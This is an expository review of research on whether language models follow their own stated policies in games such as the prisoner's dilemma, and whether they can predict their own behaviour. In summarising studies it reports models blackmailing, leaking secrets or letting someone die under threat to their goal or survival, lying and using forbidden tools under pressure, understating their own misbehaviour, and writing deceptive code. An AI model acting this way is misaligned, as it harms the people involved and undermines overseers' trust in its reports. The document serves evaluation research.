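With the plain rules, two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies playing each other earned almost exactly 3 points each per round, the reward for mutual cooperation. An aggressive strategy did worse against a cooperative one, earning 2.09. Against an aggressive opponent, however, an aggressive strategy earned more than a cooperative one, 1.81 compared with 1.55.

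Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had an attitude and drew a new strategy of that kind for every match. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and the simulation ran until only one attitude was left. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive players took over in 14% of the runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude's, compared with 33% if attitude had made no difference. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, they took over in 66% of the runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 36% with Claude's, compared with 67% by chance.

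When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, the earnings of Claude's cooperative strategies against each other fell from 2.99 to 2.07 points per round, while GPT-4o's fell only to 2.62. Two policies can therefore look equally cooperative when no mistakes occur but differ greatly when they do.

These populations show what the models write when asked for a particular attitude, which isn't necessarily what they would choose for themselves. The neutral strategies come closest to showing the models' own choice, and these strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round. Willis and colleagues think training may have biased the models towards cooperation, but the models may also have made little distinction between "neutral" and "cooperative" in this game.

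### A program

Asking for code removes the need for an interpreter:

> Write a Python function that takes both players' choices so far and returns "J" or "F".

A model might reply with this:

```
def move(mine, theirs):
    if len(mine) == 9: return "F"
    if not theirs: return "J"
    return theirs[-1]
```

This program plays tit for tat but defects in the last round. It specifies a move for all 349,525 histories, and it is a binding policy if the software runs it in place of the model. A program can also call a random-number function, which avoids the difficulty that Foster found. Its main weakness is that in an unforeseen situation, the code may produce a move the model would not have chosen.

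The evaluator can also see a program's complete policy by running it on every history. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, did this with 9,216 programs for three group games. Three smaller commercial models each wrote "collective" or "selfish" strategies in prose and then translated them into code. The researchers discarded code that wouldn't run but kept code with faulty logic, since a real user would get the faults too.

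The exhaustive test used four players and seven rounds. A player sees only how many of the three others cooperated, so each round has four possible outcomes and there are 1 + 4 + … + 4^6 = 5,461 situations. In the public-goods game, the collective programs cooperated 68% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 67% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 39% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The selfish programs cooperated 8%, 9% and 14% of the time, respectively.

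These averages can mislead because 4,096 of the 5,461 situations are in the last round. Gemini's selfish programs usually defected in that round, but they cooperated far more than the other models' in every earlier round, and groups made up entirely of them did well. A complete policy doesn't show how often each situation will come up, so the evaluator has to simulate play against particular opponents to find out.

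The published code also shows how a summary in words can mislead. One of Claude's altruistic programs has a comment describing a "strong bias toward cooperation across all conditions", but the code cooperates only a quarter of the time if nobody else cooperated in the previous round. It also has a rule for when between 10% and 25% of the others cooperated, which can never apply in a group of four because one cooperator among the other three is already 33%.

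Willis and colleagues also let simulated users copy the models and attitudes that earned the most. In the public-goods game with groups of four, 40% of users ended up with a collective attitude, and groups achieved 65% of the possible gains. With groups of 64, these figures were 11% and 4%. Selfish strategies dominated the large groups in the other two games as well.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a cooperative bias persisted in newer models, and its discussion notes the apparent conflict. Differences between the games probably explain much of it. In that study, a population of 12 played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish the one opponent who defected, whereas in an anonymous group of 64, a player who stops cooperating hurts everyone.

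### Policies that read each other

Once a policy is a piece of text, other players can read it. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses a move. This can make cooperation stable even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because CliqueBot would defect against any other program. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

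A table of past moves cannot express CliqueBot, because it responds to the opponent's program, and there are infinitely many possible programs. CliqueBot is also fragile, since one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. Theorists have designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs.

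That depends on how well models understand code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code, so it wasn't just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

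Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs against each other and revise them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Only copies instructed to deceive often wrote *feints*, code that GPT-4o judged to be designed mainly to mislead its reader. An evaluator who asks for a program should therefore run it as well as read it, particularly if the model knows someone will read it.

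In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, can split 60 units equally with the other, the recipient, or keep them all. The dictator's decision may depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies was paired with all nine, including itself, in both roles.

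A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first, and one called Selfish, which always takes everything, came last. This ranking depends heavily on the scoring. Glass scores v units as ln(1 + v), so the second 30 units are worth much less than the first 30. Sharing lowers the dictator's score by ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68 and raises the recipient's by ln 31 ≈ 3.43, about five times as much. If we keep the judge's decisions but count plain units, Selfish gets 570 and Mirror 540. Selfish rises to third, behind two strategies that are more selective about whom they share with.

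The tournament also tests prose as a format. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. All the disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a certain strategy counted as subsidising exploiters. So capable models mostly interpret these short documents the same way.

But judges can agree on what a written policy would do even when the text doesn't determine it. When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would. That rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking everything, and the text doesn't favour either outcome. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge's disposition rather than the strategy. In such cases, an evaluator who has a model interpret a written policy is partly measuring the model that interprets it.

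## How models' stated policies compare with their play in games

A full test of whether a language model follows its stated policy would use the same model and the same game throughout. The experimenter would first ask the model for a plan that gives its move in every situation. The model would then play without access to the plan, and the experimenter would compare each move with the planned move for that situation. The plan has to be hidden because a model that can reread it during play may just copy the next move from it.

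*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a design close to this. Two models play a prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a 70% chance of leading to another. Before the first round, each model privately writes a few sentences about the strategy it intends to follow throughout. The prompt says that the opponent will never see this text and that the model won't be shown it again. The models are also told that either player may occasionally take an action by accident. These accidents are useful because they create situations that two cooperative players would otherwise never reach.

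Even with this design, one match tests only part of a plan. A match lasts 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 rounds on average, so most situations never come up. The plan is also written in a few sentences of prose, which seldom cover every case. For example, a plan to cooperate but retaliate if exploited doesn't specify how long the retaliation will last.

Other experiments lack at least one part of the test, so they give only partial evidence. They also cover particular models from 2024 to 2026, and later models may behave differently.

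### Five questions, fifty times each

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, obtained memory-1 policies by questioning models node by node, and also had the models play each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. In the prompt, the researchers called the moves L and R, described the game's length only as "several rounds", and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

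| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver, roughly |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit for tat |

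*Forgiver* defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. *Generous tit for tat* copies the other player's last move but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

Pal and colleagues used settings that should make a model's output nearly deterministic. But GPT-5's answers split 27 to 23 on what to do after exploiting the other player, and Gemini's split 21 to 29 on what to do after mutual defection, so a single answer to either question would have been nearly random.

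They then checked whether each policy is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. All five are if the game never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's are if the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. Claude's policy, Forgiver, retaliates once and then tries cooperating again, so a player who always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is slightly better if the game might end after any round.

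### Changing the incentives

A sensible policy should respond to incentives. In one test, Pal and colleagues told the models the chance w that the game would end after each round, which was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. With these payoffs, always cooperating against a Grim opponent is at least as good as always defecting when w is at most 50%, and the two are equally good when w is exactly 50%.

As expected, GPT-5 cooperated less when the game was more likely to end. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated in 43 of 50 answers when the chance of ending was 1%, and in 9 of 50 when the chance was 50%. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation as the chance of ending rose. The paper's raw counts and estimated probabilities don't match for Gemini and GPT-4o in this test, but both show this decline for Gemini. Claude gave the same answers at every value.

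Llama played Grim at all four values, apart from two stray answers, but not in the original experiment. There, the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", and Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 answers after exploiting the other player. It did so in none when the prompt gave a 1% chance of ending. A game with that chance of ending lasts 100 rounds on average, which is surely "several", so the added sentence should have made little difference.

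Another test varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating, whatever the other player did. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each x, while a lone defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. The number of answers in which GPT-5 cooperated after mutual defection fell from 50 at x = 0 to 24 at x = 9. Claude remained a Forgiver for every x from 0 to 9. At x = 9, someone who always defected against Claude would average 14 points a round, compared with 10 for cooperating.

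Llama's answers changed erratically as x increased. After the other player had exploited it, Llama cooperated 50 times at x = 0, 5 times at x = 5 and 47 times at x = 10, where mutual cooperation no longer gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. None of the five models responded sensibly in every test.

### Two tables for the same model

Pal and colleagues also asked about the previous two rounds, which takes 21 questions, and some of Claude's answers changed. In the one-round version, Claude cooperated in all 50 answers after a round in which only it had defected. In the two-round version, it still did so if the other player had exploited it in the round before that, in which case its defection could have been a punishment. After any other earlier round, it cooperated in none of the 50 answers. Claude's one-round answer therefore fits a case in which it had defected to punish the other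 player, though the question gave no reason for the defection.

Against a player who always defects, the one-round table predicts that Claude will cooperate every second round. The two-round table predicts that it will cooperate only every third round, which lowers the defector's average from 3 points per round to about 2.33. This removes the defector's advantage, and the two-round policy is a Nash equilibrium in a game that almost never ends.

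An experimenter comparing Claude's play with its stated policy must therefore choose which stated policy to use. In an actual game, the model usually sees every earlier round, so neither table matches exactly.

The prompt's wording matters at least as much. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude defect in all 250 answers, although the original prompt already said that Claude's reward was the total points it collected. GPT-5 still cooperated in all 50 opening moves after the same addition. A sentence like this could cause a mismatch between a model's stated policy and its play if it appeared in only one of the two prompts.

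### What ten rounds of play could confirm

For the actual games, Pal and colleagues paired each model with every other model and with a copy of itself, which gave 15 games. They ran the set twice. The prompt gave the game's length as at least 10 rounds in one run and as 10 rounds in the other. Both prompts included all the earlier moves.

In the open-ended version, every model cooperated in every round of every game. The stated policies come close to predicting this. Four of the models had each opened with cooperation in all 50 answers. Gemini had done so in 41 of its 50, and it filled six of the 30 seats, so the chance that all six Gemini players would open with cooperation was 0.82^6, or about 30%.

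But this agreement confirms very little. When both players always cooperate, the only situations that arise are the first round and the round after mutual cooperation. Nearly all the differences between the models are in the other three entries in the table, which are never used. Claude's Forgiver, GPT-4o's Grim and an unconditional cooperator would all have produced the same record.

Pal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did reach one of the missing situations. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games, and it refused to cooperate again after a single defection. GPT-4o, a different model, said it would behave the same way. But when GPT-4 was told the chance that the game would end, it defected in every round, whereas GPT-4o still opened with cooperation when told this.

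When the prompt said that the game would last exactly 10 rounds, GPT-5 always cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated to the end. By defecting, GPT-5 gained 2 points against each of the other models but lost 2 points against its own copy.

GPT-5 said 50 times out of 50 that it would cooperate after mutual cooperation. In play, 48 of its 54 choices after mutual cooperation matched that answer, and the other six would look like broken commitments. But the question didn't mention a last round, and a memory-1 table has no row for one. A fair comparison would need an extra question about what the model does when it knows that no more rounds will follow.

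Pal and colleagues asked something similar in a separate test of a one-shot game, with "no further interaction with the other agent". For a player who cares only about points, this is the same problem as a known last round, because the other agent can't respond to the move.

| Model | Cooperated in the one-shot game | Cooperated in a known last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | always |
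| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | always |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | always |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | always |

Only GPT-5 and Llama treated the two situations alike. The difference in the other models' choices is the clearest mismatch in the study, but it isn't necessarily an inconsistency. By the last round, the other player had cooperated nine times, and an agent that returns favours could reasonably treat such a partner differently from a stranger. The models' single-letter answers don't show whether they were returning a favour or had failed to account for the game ending.

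### Plans for the next move

In some experiments, models state a plan just before making a single decision, which makes the plan much easier to compare with the choice. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) does this with sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in such an auction can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays.

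Models from the Gemma, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude families stated plans and then placed bids. Between 80 and 93% of the plans named a dollar amount, and the bids matched these amounts almost exactly, with an average gap of $0.28 for Gemma and GPT-4o, $0.40 for Gemini and $0.82 for Claude. The larger errors were in the plans. Plans that never referred to the item's value led to bids that were $4.84 too low on average.

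These models carried out their plans, but the task made this easier. Each plan covered one bid, and nothing happened between the two that could give the model a reason to depart from the plan. Foster found that models do much worse when the plan requires randomness.

A model's plan is harder to compare with its action if the model learns something in between. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each model privately decides on an action, announces an intended action to the group, and makes its final choice after seeing everyone's announcements. If a model privately plans to cooperate, sees two others announce that they will defect, and then defects, it has departed from its plan but may have followed a sensible policy all along, such as cooperating only if the others say they will. To find out, the experimenter would have to ask what the model would do after each possible set of announcements.

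A model may also have reasons to mislead its partner when it makes a promise. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples of both kept and broken promises. Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and it did. Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another exchange, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. If a model has mixed up the two options, its next move can contradict its words even though it is the move the model intended. These are selected exchanges, so they don't show how often any of this happens.

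### Forecasts several rounds ahead

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested longer forecasts in a trust game. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played the first mover as a simulated person with a given age, income, personality and other traits. The first mover had $10 and could send any whole number of dollars, which the experimenter tripled. The partner followed a fixed rule and returned $1, $3 or $5 each round, or everything it had if that was less.

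Mannekote and colleagues asked each model to forecast how much its character would send, then compared the forecasts with what the same model sent when playing that character. The average error grew as the forecasts extended from one round ahead to six, except for Llama 3.1 8B, whose error stayed flat or fell slightly with the partners who returned $3 and $5. Random sampling probably explains little of the error, because the experiment used a setting that made the models' output nearly deterministic.

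A poor forecast doesn't show that a model lacks a stable policy. Suppose a character always sends half the money it has left. If the model gets the first transfer wrong, it will also be wrong about how much money is left in the second round, so its later forecasts will be less accurate even if it understands the rule. Asking for a conditional policy avoids this problem because each question states the situation. A useful test would have been to ask these models what the character would send with, say, $6 left after receiving $3, and compare the answer with play in the same situation.

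Mannekote and colleagues also asked the models to predict differences between groups, such as whether older characters would send more than younger ones. They compared the predicted rankings with the transfers made by 50 simulated people. On a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match, the typical score was 0.8 for both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B when the researchers asked only about trust in general. It fell to 0.4 for both when the researchers also explained the game in the prompt. The scores are rather coarse, because a trait with two values, such as US citizenship, can score only −1 or 1.

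When asked for dollar amounts, the models made another kind of error, generally overestimating how much a single trait would matter. The predicted and actual shares of the variation in transfers explained by openness to experience differed by more than 50 percentage points in all three models.

Mannekote and colleagues also tested putting each model's own predictions into the prompt before it played. The match between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.4 to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.4 to 0 for Gemma. Showing a model what it said earlier can therefore make it appear more or less consistent.

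### Preferences in questionnaires and in games

An evaluator might ask a model about simpler choices instead of a policy, and infer its values from the answers. If the model also acted on those values in games, the evaluator could use them to predict its moves in situations that nobody had asked about. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested this idea with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

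The questionnaires contained 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide tokens with someone else or with an environmental cause. The games were a public-goods game, one in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and one in which they drew on a shared resource that could run out. Each game lasted one to five rounds. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt explained.

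Abels and colleagues described the model's values with a formula:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment, which never changed either player's earnings. The model puts weights m, q and e on money, inequality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of m. The statistical method allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random mistakes, so that it wouldn't treat every error as a preference.

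In the questionnaires, all three models weighted the partner's money about as heavily as their own, so *a* was close to 0.5. In the games, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in every game than in the questionnaires.

This difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose a model that puts a token into the public pool gets back 0.6 tokens, a net loss of 0.4, and its partner gets 0.8. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a model with a = 0.5 should contribute everything it has in the last round, while a model with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

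Abels and colleagues therefore used the questionnaire results to predict moves in the last round, when there were no future rounds to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they kept much of the money they were predicted to share.

The questionnaires may have had a bias of their own, so the models were not necessarily generous only when they had little to lose. In another part of the study, Abels and colleagues told the models what to value. Characters meant to give the environment no weight followed the instructions more closely in the games, where they gave it an average of 0.03, than in the questionnaires, where they gave it 0.21. Characters meant to care only about the environment followed the instructions much more closely in the questionnaires, with a weight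 of 0.95 compared with 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

Preferences estimated from one game generally matched those from the other games more closely than questionnaire answers did, particularly for money and the environment, so the models' behaviour was somewhat stable across games. However, each game had only one wording, and a model that knows its partner follows a fixed rule may care less about that partner's earnings. The questionnaires didn't ask for conditional policies, so this study can't show whether the models would have predicted their own moves correctly.

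### Working backwards from the moves

Other researchers infer a policy from play instead of asking for one. Human experiments have shown that this can be misleading when the situations that distinguish two strategies rarely arise. Studies of language models often make this inference with a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to label new cases.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network on artificial games between players who each followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay-lose-shift. When they added random errors to 5% of the moves, the network still identified the right strategy about 94% of the time. They then applied it to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models and kept the cases where its confidence was above 90%.

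Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while always cooperate was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). Mistral Large's labels were spread fairly evenly over the four strategies. When a record fitted several strategies, Huynh and colleagues counted all of them, so a player could be counted under more than one label.

That decision seems to have affected their results. The main analysis associates Arabic and Vietnamese prompts with constant defection. But the appendix appears to use only the network's single best label, and it associates English with constant defection and Vietnamese with constant cooperation.

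The 94% accuracy figure is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works on language models, since every artificial player followed one of the four strategies. Two of the strategies that Pal and colleagues found, Forgiver and Grim, aren't among those four. Suppose a partner defects only in round 3, or only in rounds 3 and 4. All the players in the table below cooperate for the first three rounds and then move as shown, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

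| Strategy | Rounds 4–6 after one defection | Rounds 4–6 after two defections |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C, C | D, D, C |
| Forgiver | D, C, C | D, C, C |
| Grim | D, D, D | D, D, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, D | D, C, C |

After a single defection, a classifier with these four labels would label Forgiver "tit for tat" and Grim "win-stay, lose-shift", and both labels would fit every move. GPT-4o's stated policy was Grim, so some of its many win-stay, lose-shift labels could be for Grim play. This is only a guess, because the games had different prompts. Two short games, one with each partner, would distinguish all four strategies.

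Several of the same researchers handle the problem more carefully in a later paper, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). They describe their labels as resemblances and report how they assigned each one. They collected 10,000 ten-round games from five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. To assign a label, they first looked for an exact match with one of the same four strategies, and used a neural network only when several strategies matched or none did.

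Most records did not cleanly match any of the four strategies. Of the records labelled tit for tat, 94.6% fit no strategy exactly, as did 97.1% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. Records labelled constant cooperation or constant defection were exact fits much more often. When the payoffs were not tiny, only 3.5% of Claude's records matched exactly one strategy, compared with 53.6% of Qwen's. The full cooperation that Pal and colleagues observed would have been ambiguous under this method because it fits three of the four strategies.

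Han and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude's ranged only from 37% to 45%. For a model like Grok, a policy stated for payoffs of 3 and 5 could poorly predict its play at 300 and 500, even if the model followed the policy perfectly in the original game.

One result makes the models' moves hard to interpret. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when Han and colleagues told them they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, at every payoff scale. Han and colleagues couldn't establish why, but the models may have misread the payoffs. The numbers were penalties, with 6 each for mutual defection, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for a lone defector and 10 for a lone cooperator. If a model mistook them for rewards, cooperating would always score higher,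 so a selfish player would cooperate. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal as maximising a reward, and Huynh and colleagues suspected Claude 3.5 Haiku of the same mistake in Vietnamese. A classifier would label such a player an unconditional cooperator, but asking the model directly which outcome it preferred could reveal the misunderstanding.

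## What models say they would do outside games

For open-ended work such as managing a company's servers, an agent's conditional policy is in practice a set of forecasts of what it would do in the situations someone thought to ask about. For example, an evaluator might ask what the agent would do if the fastest way to finish a job would destroy someone's only backup, and the agent might answer, "I would stop and ask."

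That answer could be a prediction, a statement of what an agent ought to do, or a commitment. If the agent later deletes the backup, it has made a false prediction or broken a commitment, but a statement about what it ought to do may still be correct.

Commitment is the hardest of these to rely on. If the evaluator asks for a promise in one conversation and the agent works in another, the agent has no record of what it promised. Unless someone writes the promise into the agent's instructions or has software enforce it, the agent will act as promised only if whatever produced the promise also produces the action.

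A model explicitly asked to predict its own behavior may state a rule instead. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked six models how often "you" would do something in 100 similar situations, and how often a typical AI assistant would. Of the answers about "you", 72% were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about the typical assistant. The replies about "you" tended to state a rule, such as "I would not". Asked about assistants in general, the same model might predict 100, reasoning that they give a lot of weight to a confident user.

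### Does a model's forecast describe that model?

Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment tests whether such forecasts contain any knowledge of the particular model making them. They used nine models and ran three of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- academic knowledge
- giving in when a user disputes a correct answer
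- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent
- handing the airline's customer over to a human
- blackmailing someone, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the agent's goal or survival is under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test with disputed answers, for example, each academic subject is a condition, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. They then compared the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 means they don't track them at all.

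| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test material | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test material | 0.28 |
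| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test material | 0.35 |
| The model's behaviour in similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Extra information helped models predict their own behaviour. When given the exact test material, they predicted it no better if the question was about them than if it was about AI agents in general. Their answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better, although the data don't rule out a modest improvement.

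In some evaluations there was little for a model to know about itself. Models find the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in academic knowledge was specific to a model. For breaking the airline's policy the figure was about 97%, which should have given self-knowledge plenty of room to show. Yet self-predictions there had a correlation of only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 with the test material. (That evaluation had just seven conditions in the final test, so neither figure is precise.)

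The 0.04 in the first row is a correlation, so it measures whether models can predict which conditions make them more likely to misbehave, not whether they can predict that they usually behave well. A model that gives the same answer for every condition scores zero, however close that answer is to the truth. Blandfort and Pawar also excluded nine combinations of model and evaluation in which the model never misbehaved. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in 20 attempts at each of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal conditions, so a forecast of "I would never do that" would have been highly accurate there.

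Models that misbehaved understated how often they did so. Their self-reports from a description were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates, and 42 points below for the use of forbidden tools. Excluding models that never misbehaved widens the average gap, because their denials would have been accurate. But this exclusion can't explain why models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate was harmful.

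Observing models in similar scenarios did not generally produce better forecasts than self-reports. An auxiliary model turned each description into 25 short scripts, the model under test played each one twice, and a grader counted how often it took the action in question. The average correlation was 0.14, but for the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios it was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for self-reports.

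Surprisingly, the 0.56 fell to 0.27 when the script writer also saw the original test material. The new scripts copied the format of an email inbox but seldom recreated the pressure that led to harm. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the lethal scenario, even though some had let the person die up to 85% of the time in the original. So an evaluator can also make a bad forecast by staging a situation instead of asking a question.

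### Foreseeing a single reply

A model might still be able to predict its response to one prompt, even if it can't estimate how often it would respond a certain way across many. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark with nine kinds of question about a model's behaviour. Some ask whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. Others ask how likely the model is to answer correctly or what its full reply would be.

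The skill score compares each model with a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, but it does no better than the dummy predictor, so its skill score is zero. Current models beat the dummy predictor but were far from perfect. More capable models weren't always better, and several frontier models showed less skill than smaller ones at predicting whether edits would change their answers.

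In one example, Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a grade-school maths problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had said it would not change their answer.

Another example shows how a model can answer a different question from the one it was asked. Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds the largest number in a list. It used an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also asked for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all five. Opus had predicted no loops in either case, because the new names "doesn't require actual loop constructs". As an account of what the prompt required, this was correct. As a prediction of what Opus would write, it was wrong. (Five attempts are few, though, and one more loop in the original set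 would have turned the correct label into "no change".)

Zeng and colleagues improved these forecasts by training models on questions about their own recorded behaviour, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training on a mixture of question types raised the average skill of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on data they had not trained on. Training on one type often helped with others. Training only on forecasts about long conversations helped Llama and GPT-OSS but hurt Qwen.

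Blandfort and Pawar found much narrower gains when they trained four models to predict their own behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict its tendency to say yes whatever the question, and the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed that tendency by about 27 percentage points, compared with only 5 points for Gemma 4 31B. The gains in prediction did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

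The training method may explain part of this difference. Blandfort and Pawar used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Zeng and colleagues also tried this method and found that it failed on kinds of question that were not in the training data. They also checked whether the training had made their behavioural records out of date, but updating the records made no significant difference.

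Zeng and colleagues don't conclude that the trained models had privileged knowledge of themselves. If the models had such knowledge, Llama should predict its own answers better than Qwen does. But when the researchers trained both to predict how often edits would change Llama's answers, Qwen could do better. A general ability to work out how language models respond to prompts would explain this. In a similar comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS, however, each model predicted itself better than the other did.

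Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reach the opposite conclusion. They gave models four tasks and did not let them reason step by step before predicting. Models had to:

- predict a particular word in their next reply
- predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- work out which of five similar questions had produced one of their replies
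- guess a secret word from clues that another copy of the same model had written

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The ethical dilemmas are the closest to a conditional policy. GPT-5.2's predictions of the view it would reach after reasoning were closer to that view than its immediate opinions were, so it seems to have had some information about where its reasoning would lead.

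This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because the two experiments test different things. A model reading a prompt has already begun computing its next word, so it may have access to information about that word, but no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this explanation.

Models could show the advantage that Naphade and colleagues found without any knowledge of their own tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a different, named model would do on academic questions, the predictions fit the predictor's own results better than the named model's (0.28 against 0.21). Reading the question had apparently started the model answering it, which affected the prediction. A model that does this will seem better at predicting itself than at predicting others. The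 clue game has a similar problem, since two copies of a model can share word associations without either having any knowledge of them.

For an evaluator, it matters what a stated policy requires a model to predict. A model may have some advantage in predicting its next reply, as when it is asked "Which letter do you choose now?" The evidence for self-knowledge is much weaker when the question concerns a tendency across many long tasks, such as "Would you ever delete a backup to finish a job?"

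### Can a questionnaire measure the safety of an agent?

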